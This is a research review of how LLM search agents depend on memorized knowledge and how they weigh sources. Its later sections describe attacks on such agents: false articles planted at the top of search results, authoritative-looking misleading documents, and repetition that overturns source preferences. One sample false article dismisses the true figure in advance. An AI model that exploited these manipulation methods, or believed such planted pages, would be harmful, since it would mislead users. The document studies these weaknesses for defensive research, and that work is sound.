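In a preliminary experiment, web search also made some models' estimates worse. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models for statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They had calculated the answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to find them on a web page. Web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The error of GPT-5.2, the least accurate of the four models tested, roughly halved, but on only 32 questions, so this could be chance. None of these models is known to be small.

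In the third check, the researchers traced where the agents' queries came from. They counted a query as the model's own if its key information first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were its own, and the share rose above 60% late in the search.

This measure doesn't separate memory from reasoning. LiteResearcher's idea of looking for an interview came from its own reasoning, not from any memory of Marr. Some of the large agents' queries probably came from reasoning too.

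The agents also did not use much of what they found. After a search returned a supporting document, its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the unused documents may have repeated facts the agent already had. Even so, small models are not the only ones that fail to use good pages.

The researchers call this pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence". An agent guesses from what it already knows, uses search mainly to check the guess, and gets lost when it has no good guess.

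### Questions about the last 90 days

To test agents without this help, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depended on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from constantly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.

Models can sometimes guess recent facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), one model answered 24 of 103 questions correctly without search, although the facts had changed after its training ended. LiveBrowseComp therefore uses facts that are obscure as well as recent. For example, it favors films with few ratings and no box-office revenue. Reviewers removed any question that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

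One sample question asks for a film made by two production companies. One of them is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

The new questions were about as hard for people as the BrowseComp questions. A separate group tried questions from both benchmarks and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

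The agents did much worse on the new questions. Eleven models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp, but only 28.0% to 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp. The drop ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 35.8 points for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. All of the agents scored far higher than the people on BrowseComp, but the weakest scored slightly lower than the people on the new questions.

The table shows the open models. The two middle columns count success in any of four attempts, while the last two give the average over four attempts.

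| Model | Parameters | No tools | Search, evidence removed | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | – | – | 51.4 | 37.6 |
| GLM 5.0 | 744 billion | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 754 billion | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 |
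| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 |

The rankings also changed. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked last of these seven models on BrowseComp but second on LiveBrowseComp. The researchers infer that the models that relied most on memory for their BrowseComp scores fell furthest.

The figures support this only weakly. If the lost points came only from remembered answers, MiniMax M2.5 should have fallen much further than the others, because it could answer about twice as many questions without tools. But it fell by 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 fell by 34.1 and the two Kimi models by about 30, so something else must have contributed. Knowledge too vague to produce an answer may still help an agent choose its next search. Alternatively, the agents' tools, which relied on one search service, may have had trouble finding or opening recent, obscure pages. The human results count against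 this second explanation, though people may cope better with a badly indexed website.

Every model in this experiment had at least 230 billion parameters, so it is unclear what the results mean for small models. If search works well mainly for agents that can guess, a model that stores few facts will search badly. But guessing never helped small models much, so their performance may also drop less when it stops working.

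### The same questions with the names changed

Comparing old facts with new ones always leaves some doubt about whether the new questions are harder. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by asking the same questions about two parallel worlds. The researchers took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and renamed every person, place and organization consistently. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and if Toronto became Metrovale, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also shifted the dates by a fixed number of years. A language model wrote over 6,000 linked pages about the renamed world, and the researchers then made a matching set with the real names restored.

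The facts have the same structure in both worlds, so each question needs the same reasoning. Only in the real world can the model recall anything about the people and places involved. Gu and colleagues call the difference the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P(real) − P(renamed),

where P is the model's score. They measured it on 1,200 multi-hop questions that each needed between two and four facts. In one condition the model had no documents. In another it got a single round of retrieval. In a third it alternated between reasoning and retrieval, and in the last the researchers simply supplied the right pages mixed with irrelevant ones. The table shows F1 scores for two of the models.

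| Condition | GPT-5 mini, real | GPT-5 mini, renamed | Gap | gpt-oss-20B, real | gpt-oss-20B, renamed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 17.1 | 1.6 | 15.5 |
| One round of retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 41.0 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| Reasoning and retrieval alternate | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 18.4 | 12.3 |
| Right pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 66.4 | 76.7 | −10.3 |

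Knowing about the real world didn't help the models when they had the right pages. They did slightly better when the names were invented, probably because what they had memorized couldn't interfere with what they read. This is the best evidence that missing facts about people and places matter little for reading.

A single round of retrieval raised scores in both worlds but widened the gap between them. One question is who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. A search on the question should find the page about Reynolds but may miss the one about Vancouver, because the question doesn't mention the city. Without that second page, the model can still answer "George Vancouver" from memory in the real world, but not in the renamed one.

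Alternating between reasoning and retrieval reduces the problem, because the first page can supply the name needed for the next search. The gap fell from 25.4 points to 16.2 for GPT-5 mini and from 20.1 to 8.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The smaller gap for gpt-oss-20B is misleading, because its scores fell in both worlds. It had trouble following the required format.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the search engine. In a single round of retrieval for GPT-5 mini, the top five results included 56.1% of the needed pages in the real world but only 45.0% in the renamed one. The engine indexed the pages with a language model, which may also have depended on familiar names. An engine that only matches words might not have this weakness, although it would have others.

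Gu and colleagues also tested whether knowledge helps an agent navigate between pages. The agent was given a starting page and a target page, and had to get from one to the other by clicking links. Since it already knew the target, memory could only help it choose a route. When GPT-5 mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8% of the time in the real world and 19.8% in the renamed one. Letting it read the pages raised the first figure only slightly, to 52.3%, but raised the second to 30.6%. Reading can therefore replace some of the missing knowledge, but far from all of it.

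The agents' written reasoning shows that they used knowledge from outside the pages they visited. On the way to a page about the Brussels area, one noted that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably linked to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. GPT-5 mini mentioned at least one name that had not appeared on the pages it had visited in 48% of its steps when it saw only links, and in 35% when it could read the pages.

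### Small models and unfamiliar facts

The smallest model in that study had 20 billion parameters. The closest test of fresh facts for smaller models is *LiveSearchBench* (2025), which compares copies of Wikidata from two different months and turns the new or changed facts into questions. One set of 300 questions covers facts added in late 2021, which the models had probably seen in training. The other covers facts added between May and August 2025, after their training. The table shows exact-match accuracy for each model answering directly and for a version trained as a search agent with Search-R1.

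| Model | 2021, no search | 2021, search agent | 2025, no search | 2025, search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 | 44.9 | 3.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7 | 38.0 | 2.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9 | 54.8 | 7.0 | 28.4 |

With search, Qwen2.5-14B led Qwen2.5-3B by 16.8 points on the 2021 questions and by 7.4 on the 2025 ones. We would expect the lead to shrink on newer facts if small models have less world knowledge to lose. But all the scores were lower on the 2025 questions, which narrows the gaps between them. In relative terms, the larger model's lead fell only from 44% to 35%, and with one round of ordinary retrieval it rose from 45% to 65%.

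The small models' accuracy also fell by more than the loss of memorized answers can explain. Qwen2.5-3B could answer only 11.7% of the 2021 questions without search, but as a search agent it scored 17 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2021 ones. The results on the simplest questions are the most informative, because these questions name the thing to look up and a model shouldn't need a clever guess to search for it. One example asks which country will host ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. With one round of retrieval, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on these simple questions fell from 64.0% for 2021 to 23.3% for 2025.

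Poor coverage by the search engine is a likely cause. The researchers note that their simplest questions often concern rare or newly added subjects with few pages about them. On the 2025 facts, some models did better on questions with several clues than on the simple ones, presumably because the extra clues helped the search engine. The researchers also warn that the two sets may happen to differ in difficulty. LiveSearchBench shows that small search agents do badly on new facts, but missing knowledge explains only part of that.

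An invented world with its own search engine removes most of this doubt. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) created about 3,600 fictional people, places and organizations and had a language model write a page about each. They kept a connection between two pages only if at least 5 of 15 trial searches found the second page. Every question therefore has an answer that an agent can find, and no model can have learned it from ordinary training text.

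The simple questions follow a single chain of facts. The complex ones combine several chains, for example by asking which of two people is older when the agent must first identify both. Some need as many as 12 steps.

| Model | Parameters | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 4 billion | 23.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 4 billion | 52.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8 billion | 17.6% | 3.3% |
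| Qwen3-8B, trained | 8 billion | 75.0% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 69.4% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 52.6% | 24.4% |

After training, the small model matched Kimi K2 on the simple questions and came close on the complex ones. But Zhang and colleagues had trained it in the same invented world they used for the test, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 had no such practice. The test questions were new to the small model, but they came from the same pages and had the same kinds of structure as its training questions. It may also have learned some of that world's facts during training.

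DeepSeek V3.2 is better compared with the untrained small model, which it beat by 46 points on the simple questions even though neither model could have known any of the facts. A large model's advantage in search must therefore come partly from skill. Size also mattered among the trained models. After the same kind of training, Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-4B by 22 points on simple questions and almost 21 on complex ones.

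The training also worked outside the invented world. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of ordinary factual questions, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using a copy of Wikipedia. Without search, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 11.4% and Qwen3-8B averaged 32.6%. As trained search agents, they averaged 55.0% and 59.3%, so the gap between them shrank from 21 points to 4. Scores without search depend heavily on the prompt, so the 21-point gap may be exaggerated. But on questions that need only a few obvious searches, a small model can evidently make up for most of the facts it lacks.

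Older benchmarks can hide how well a small model searches compared with a large one when the large model can answer most of the questions from memory and the small one has to look most of them up. On HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B scored 26.3% without search and 59.9% with it. In *CMASS* (2026), a large model called Sol scored 89.7% on HotpotQA without search and 94.6% with it.

### Do small models lose less?

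Smaller models probably lose fewer points when their knowledge stops helping, but they still tend to end up behind larger ones. Gu and colleagues found this pattern in two gpt-oss models, although both are much larger than a small model. When the models could read the pages while following links, the 120-billion-parameter model lost 15.3 points in the renamed world and the 20-billion-parameter model lost 9.1. The larger model still reached the target more often there, 30.3% of the time compared with 22.4%.

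LiteResearcher's BrowseComp score gives a rough upper limit on how well it would do on LiveBrowseComp. The untrained model it started from scored only 1.8% on BrowseComp, so LiteResearcher probably remembered few of the answers and got most of its 27.5% by searching. If it did as well on LiveBrowseComp's fresh questions, it would be about level with MiniMax M2.5, which scored 28.0% and has more than 50 times as many parameters. But LiteResearcher scored only 20.3% on BrowseComp without the model that compresses its history, and the agents on LiveBrowseComp didn't have that help. The LiveSearchBench results also suggest that a small agent would lose something on fresh facts. LiteResearcher would probably finish behind all eleven large models on LiveBrowseComp, though by less than its BrowseComp score suggests.

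A model that recalls few answers can still become a strong search agent. *REDSearcher* (2026), whose team overlaps with LiveBrowseComp's, describes an agent with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Without tools, it had the lowest scores of the systems compared, but with tools it scored 80.1% on GAIA, above the 76.7% listed for GPT-5, and 42.1% on BrowseComp. When it could clear its history and start again after filling its context window, its BrowseComp score rose to 57.4%.

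Its training questions may explain both results. The developers discarded any question that a language model could answer without tools, so the agent was trained only on questions that required a search. This may have made it less likely to answer from memory, in which case its low score without tools understates how much knowledge it has stored. With 30 billion parameters, it can also store several times as much as a small model, and some of that knowledge probably helps it search even when it can't answer from memory.

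Practice at searching didn't make up for all missing knowledge. An intermediate stage of REDSearcher's training raised its score from 34.7% to 40.4% on BrowseComp and from 26.8% to 38.8% on the Chinese version. But its score fell from 32.3% to 31.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, where questions often depend on specialist concepts, which are hard to look up.

The tests with invented names don't measure this kind of knowledge. Gu and colleagues replaced names and dates but deliberately kept ordinary concepts, such as what a university is. Fresh questions also draw on old knowledge. In the LiveBrowseComp question about the film, a model that recognizes the description of "zero-based budgeting" can search for a production company with a similar name, while other models have to find the term first.

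## Can models tell good sources from bad, and do they act on it?

In most of the tests so far, the pages were assumed to be true, and the model only had to find and use them. A search agent on the open web will also find pages that are wrong. Models can generally rank an encyclopedia above fan fiction when asked, yet they often repeat the fan fiction's claims. In one experiment, a single false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%.

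Small models recognize the main kinds of source about as well as large ones do, but they probably know less about particular publishers. None of the experiments with planted falsehoods tested a small model as a search agent, so conclusions about how one would handle them are inferences.

### Reputation and corroboration

A model can choose between the railway company's date of 1908 and the travel blog's 1911 by reputation, which requires knowing something about who published each page and how often they are right. It can also look for independent pages that support either date.

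Corroboration works even when none of the publishers appeared in the model's training data. It takes more compute, because the agent has to search again and keep several pages in its context window.

A small model should be worse at judging sources by reputation, since remembering publishers' records takes up parameters. Checking a claim against other sources depends more on searching and reading, which training has improved a lot in small models. This reasoning is mostly inference, but there is some evidence that smaller models know less about publishers.

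Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only the domain names of 7,523 news sites. Each model had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it didn't know the site. The latest version covers nine models from 2024. The smallest with a published size is the mid-sized Llama 3.1 8B.

Within each company's family of models, larger models declined to rate a site more often, and smaller ones made more errors. The researchers checked 200 sites by hand and counted an error when a model mistook a site for another organization's or rated a site it hadn't identified. For example, five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

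The ratings themselves varied less with size. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of human experts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation), with little difference between models. But the comparison leaves out every site that any model declined to rate, and those are the obscure ones where a small model is most likely to be guessing.

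The models' ratings agreed with each other (0.79) much more than with the experts' ratings, probably because the models were trained on similar text. A second model is therefore a poor check on the first. In the American data, all nine models' ratings also leaned toward liberal outlets.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on small models. The researchers tested 12 models, including one with 1 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. They showed each model two news stories with the same content under the names of different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models consistently favored some outlets. The smallest Llama and Qwen models chose more evenly, and their rankings had less in common with those of other models, as we would expect if they knew less about the outlets. However,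 they may have had that knowledge and not used it.

A model also has to connect the label it sees with the source's reputation. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the label gave its name, but only 53% when the label gave its handle on X. There was no such drop when the label gave the service's web address, which is what a search agent usually sees.

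Recognizing what kind of source a page comes from is much easier. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented names for newspapers, government offices, private individuals and social media accounts, such as the "Hearthview District Daily Sun", and asked models to sort them by type. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B both got 98% right, and all the larger models got 99% or 100%.

So a small model can probably tell that a railway company and a travel blog are different kinds of source, even if it has heard of neither. On a subject as obscure as a provincial funicular, a large model may have no more information for judging the sources than a small one does.

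### Stated judgment and behavior

Knowing which source is better is useful only if it changes the answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether it does in *The SMeL Test*, using documents about made-up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of seven sources. The reliable ones were Encyclopedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia. The others were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and rambling conspiratorial text with no named author. Each document came with the web address of its supposed source.

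The test has three tasks:

1. The model receives one unreliable document that answers the question, along with 15 irrelevant pages. It should reply "I don't know".
2. The model receives a reliable and an unreliable document that give slightly different numbers. It should give the reliable one's number.
3. The model writes a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document. It should leave out anything that only the unreliable one contains.

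In one pair, the Britannica entry puts an agency's budget at $11 billion, while a character in a fan fiction story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

The table shows each model's failure rate, in percent, averaged over the sources. The summary column covers only 4chan and the unattributed text.

| Model | Unreliable source alone | Sources conflict | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.5 | 30.0 | 58.8 |
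| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 23.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4 | 30.3 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.6 | 32.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 20.3 | 26.9 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 98.7 | 4.2 | 19.7 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.7 | 5.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 51.8 | 9.3 | 8.1 |

The larger open models did hardly any better than the smaller ones. When sources conflicted, the larger Gemma clearly beat the 4-billion-parameter version only against the unattributed text, where it was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 34% for the smaller model. The larger Llama is a newer version than the smaller one, but it did worse on the summaries and no better on any other task.

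Gemma 3 4B had a 30% error rate, with "I don't know" counted as an error. A model that ignored the sources and picked one of the two numbers at random would be wrong half the time, so Gemma was evidently giving the better source some extra weight, though not nearly enough.

The first column probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt required models to discard sources that were "less trustworthy", but this task included no other relevant source to compare with. It also required them to write only the answer, so a model couldn't reply "$9.5 billion, according to a fan fiction story", which would be a good answer. Savkin and colleagues trained their small models to follow whatever passage they receive, and a model trained this way would fail this task even when working as intended. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer about half the time with the same prompt, so it was possible to follow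 the instructions.

Reasoning models did far better than non-reasoning models when two sources conflicted. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that this is because reasoning models write down their judgment of each source and can then base their answer on it. This is encouraging for small reasoning models, but the test didn't include any. The benefit was also uneven, since OpenAI's reasoning models nearly always repeated the unreliable source when it was the only one, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o on the summaries.

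According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, every model could identify the better sources when asked separately. But in one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow its own correct judgment. It wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the story only if another source supported it. No other source did, but its draft still mentioned that the agency might run grant programs, an idea that came only from the story, and its final summary gave the program's name, the "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

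The opposite also happened. In a version of the test with real news articles, the researchers inserted conflicting trivial details into a Reuters story and an unreliable story on the same subject, such as Colin Powell wearing a yellow shirt in one and a pink shirt in the other. Gemini wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but then answered that it didn't know.

Models made more errors on these real articles than on the invented documents. The error rate rose from 32% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 20% to 29% for GPT-4o. Fake news stories are written much like real ones, whereas a 4chan post looks nothing like an encyclopedia entry. The models were probably relying partly on style, which is easy to imitate.

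The order of the documents also affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was 7 to 19 points higher when the reliable source came first. GPT-4o often did better when the reliable source came last, by as much as 22 points. Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini were mostly unaffected. In a search agent, the search engine chooses the order, so with some models its ranking will influence which page the answer is based on.

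### Which source wins a conflict

The SMeL Test compares very reliable sources with very unreliable ones, but most conflicts on the web are between sources that are harder to rank. Schuster and colleagues measured finer preferences between sources in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including the two small ones mentioned earlier. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, building or product. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two.

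The researchers first left the tables without sources and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. They then added a source to each table and measured the change:

preference for A's source = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources).

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% probability when neither table has a source. If this rises to 65% when A comes from a government office and B from a social media account, the model has a 15-point preference for the government office. The researchers ran every comparison with the tables in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second table.

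The models largely agreed in ranking government sources first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

This preference is a sensible default, but it can go wrong. A local historian with a blog may know more about a funicular railway than the national transport ministry does. The experiment can't measure how often the preference leads to the right answer, because the people and buildings were invented and neither value was correct.

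Repetition easily overturned the ranking. The researchers attributed one answer to a government source and the other to a social media source, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table shows how much each way shifted the models' preferences on average.

| Support for the social media answer | Change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different account | 33.9 points |
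| One table that names both accounts as its source | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from a single account | 30.0 points |

The first two cases contain the same evidence, since two accounts support the claim in each. But the models switched to the social media answer only when the text appeared twice. The third case contains no extra evidence, because an account that repeats itself is still one source, yet this case had almost as large an effect as the first.

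The models responded to how many times a claim appeared in their input, but barely to how many sources corroborated it. Copies of the travel blog would therefore push them toward answering 1911.

Repetition had an especially large effect relative to source preference in Gemma 3 4B. The model's initial preference for a government office over a social media account was only 3.4 points, and repetition changed it by 33.2 points. Instructions to ignore repetition helped models somewhat, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better.

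They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as its actual one but significantly stronger. In 38, the model stated one preference and acted on the opposite one. Khan and colleagues found similar mismatches with real outlets, journals and shops. A model's stated preferences therefore don't reliably predict which sources will shape its answers, so the answers themselves have to be tested.

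These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Reasoning models did much better on the SMeL Test's conflicts, so some of these models might be less swayed by repetition if they could write out their reasoning before answering.

Another version let the models choose "Can't be answered", which was arguably the right response. With sources attached, Llama 3.2 3B gave this option an average probability of 3.8% and Gemma 3 4B gave it 1.6%, compared with 45.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because OLMo 2, which also has 32 billion parameters, gave it 0.2%.

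### Good newspapers and bad ones

Telling a newspaper from a social media account doesn't help when two newspapers disagree. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models using 132 real news outlets that experts had rated for reliability. Each model answered a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973, then answered again after being told that a named outlet had given a different figure.

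When the question and the figure were the same and only the outlet differed, models moved their answers further for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one about as often as chance would predict. They responded weakly to both an outlet's popularity and its reliability, but roughly twice as strongly to popularity. Larger and newer models were no better. The smallest model with a published size had 7 billion parameters, so any conclusion about small models is an inference. But if size makes no difference from 7 billion parameters up, a small model is unlikely to do well.

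The researchers also checked whether models moved further when the new figure was closer to the truth. If T is the true value, P the model's first answer and C the outlet's figure, the improvement on offer is

I = |P − T| − |C − T|.

Say the true value is 40 and the model first answers 60. Accepting a claim of 40 would improve the answer by 20, while accepting a claim of 80 would make it worse by 20. The models changed their answers by about the same amount in both cases. Larger and newer models did do better here, presumably because they more often had a rough idea of the answer.

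This fits another result, that models made the best use of outside information on the sets of questions where their first answers were already the most accurate. But a small model depends most on its sources for the subjects it knows least about, where it is also least able to notice a bad claim.

The finding about outlets may be a little unfair to the models. The researchers assigned true and false figures to outlets regardless of the outlets' reliability, so a respected newspaper was as likely as a disreputable one to be off by a factor of three. If a model can roughly estimate the answer, it is reasonable for it to ignore the outlet's name. A bare statement that a newspaper "said" a number is also weaker evidence than an article with an author, a date and a source of its own.

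In a full research system, apparent authority had a much larger effect. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) gave misleading documents to Google's Gemini Deep Research, which could also search the web.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), the system was much more likely to adopt the false conclusion when the documents looked authoritative. It did so 54% of the time when they looked highly authoritative, 46% when they looked moderately so, and 8% when they seemed to have little authority. Documents written like research papers misled it most often (54%), and social media posts least often (28%).

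The system was right to discount the weak sources, but anyone who can imitate a strong source can exploit this. One misleading document succeeded 27% of the time and three succeeded 54% of the time, while adding a fourth and fifth made no clear difference.

An agent also weighs sources when it decides which pages to open. *WildSEEK* (2026) compared three commercial models and found that GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible web sources and Gemini 3.1 the smallest. Their search engines may explain part of the difference.

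### One false article in the search results

Most of the experiments above give the model its documents. An agent that finds a suspicious claim can do better by searching again. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether agents do this.

The researchers used GPT-5 to generate four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. In the main runs, 43% of the sites were unreliable. The researchers wrote questions about these worlds and dropped any that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four tries, which left 587. Agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds, and tried every question ten times under each of two conditions. In one, the search engine ranked articles by relevance. The other was identical except that the researchers put a false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search.

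One question is about the maximum penalty for a certain violation of an invented law on AI agents. The correct answer, $2.5 million, appears in at least four articles on different sites. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a compliance review that doesn't exist, and says the $2.5 million figure is a common mistake from an early draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

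| Model | Ordinary results | False article first | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The agents hardly reacted to the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article, although it could have made many more. The agents also stayed confident when they were wrong.

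Searching more would not have been enough by itself. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million. This happened even though the agents' prompt included a warning that some articles might contain fabrications and instructions to be skeptical and check several sources against each other.

People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the questions were answerable. The check used only 50 questions, all from one of the four worlds. Each question appeared under both conditions, so someone may have remembered an answer from the first time. Even so, only a very large error could explain the gap with GPT-5.

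The sites were invented, so models couldn't know their reputations, and this was almost purely a test of corroboration. On the real web, an agent might recognize a disreputable site and skip it, and a large model would be better at that. Unlike an ordinary mistake on a travel blog, each false article was written to contradict the answer to a particular question, and the one about the penalty dismissed the truth in advance. The results therefore measure only what a deliberate attack could achieve against models from 2024 and 2025 with one plain prompt.

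The scores of o4-mini and o1-mini don't measure the effect of false articles, because a model that already gets everything wrong can't score any lower. The scores are also strangely low, given that o4-mini correctly answered about a quarter of a sample of BrowseComp questions, which are hard, in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Shah and Ozgur report that nearly all answers were in the right format, so the cause of the low scores isn't clear. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so their scores aren't evidence about small models.

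### Newer agents and harder evidence

Newer models have the same weakness. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which no truthful document states the answer. The agent has to work it out from records, and two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. It can do this by combining a vendor list, certificate dates and delivery logs. In a second condition, the researchers added a short trade-press review that names the wrong supplier.

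The last column shows how often an agent gave the planted answer to a question it had got right without the false document.

| Model | Records only | False document added | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

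Nearly all of these agents could combine the records themselves, but they mostly stopped doing so once a page offered an answer. This task is harder than choosing between two pages that each state a date, because an agent that hasn't yet combined the records has no particular reason to doubt a trade review. The size of the drop also depends on the agent framework, since GPT-5.4 lost 48 points instead of 66 in a different one.

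The researchers separate two ways of failing. Let r be the probability that the agent finds evidence against the false claim before it stops searching. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the false answer without such evidence, and δ₁ the probability that it does so despite having it. Its overall chance of giving the false answer is then

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁.

More searching raises r, but this helps only if δ₁ is lower than δ₀. GPT-5's runs with five or six articles in the invented web are examples of the second failure. In *DRNOISE*, agents that gave the false answer tended to search less and read fewer of the records. This suggests that stopping early was a large part of the problem, though some of these agents had already seen the evidence they needed.

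Even a small chance of stopping before each search can add up. Suppose an agent needs five more searches to disprove the claim, and before each one there is a 20% chance that it settles for the answer it has. The probability that it stops too soon is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if it never makes a mistake once it has the evidence.

Qwen3-32B, the smallest model here with a known size, switched least often. But it solved only about 13 of the 100 tasks to begin with, and those were probably the easiest ones, so this doesn't show that smaller models are safer.

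A trained small agent such as LiteResearcher answers more questions correctly, so false pages could turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones. Its training rewarded correct final answers, but Qu and colleagues don't describe planting false pages for it to reject. In their Always-Search prompt, Liu and colleagues even told the model to trust the search engine. The small agents also read most pages through a summarizer, and a short summary may keep a false claim but hide signs that it is unreliable, such as the publisher's name, a conspiratorial tone or a missing citation.

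## How can source quality be weighed, and how much does it help?

Suppose a search agent has narrowed a question to two answers, A and B, that seem equally likely. It then finds three pages that give A and one that gives B. Pages like the first three are right 60% of the time, and pages like the last one are right 90% of the time.

A page that is right 60% of the time is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely to give A when A is true as when B is true. The better page is nine times as likely to give B when B is true. If the pages are independent, these ratios multiply:

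odds of A = 1.5³ × 1/9 = 0.375.

That gives A a 27% chance of being right, so the agent should answer B, even though most pages give A. The table shows A's odds if the better page is less accurate, or if the three pages copied one another and so count as one. The agent should answer A when those odds are above 1.

| Accuracy of the page that gives B | Odds of A, three independent pages | Odds of A, three copies |
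|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 1.45 | 0.64 |

If the pages are independent, B is the better answer once its page is more than about 77% accurate, so a rough rating of that page is good enough unless its true accuracy is close to 77%. If the other pages are copies of one another, B is the better answer whenever its page is more than 60% accurate.

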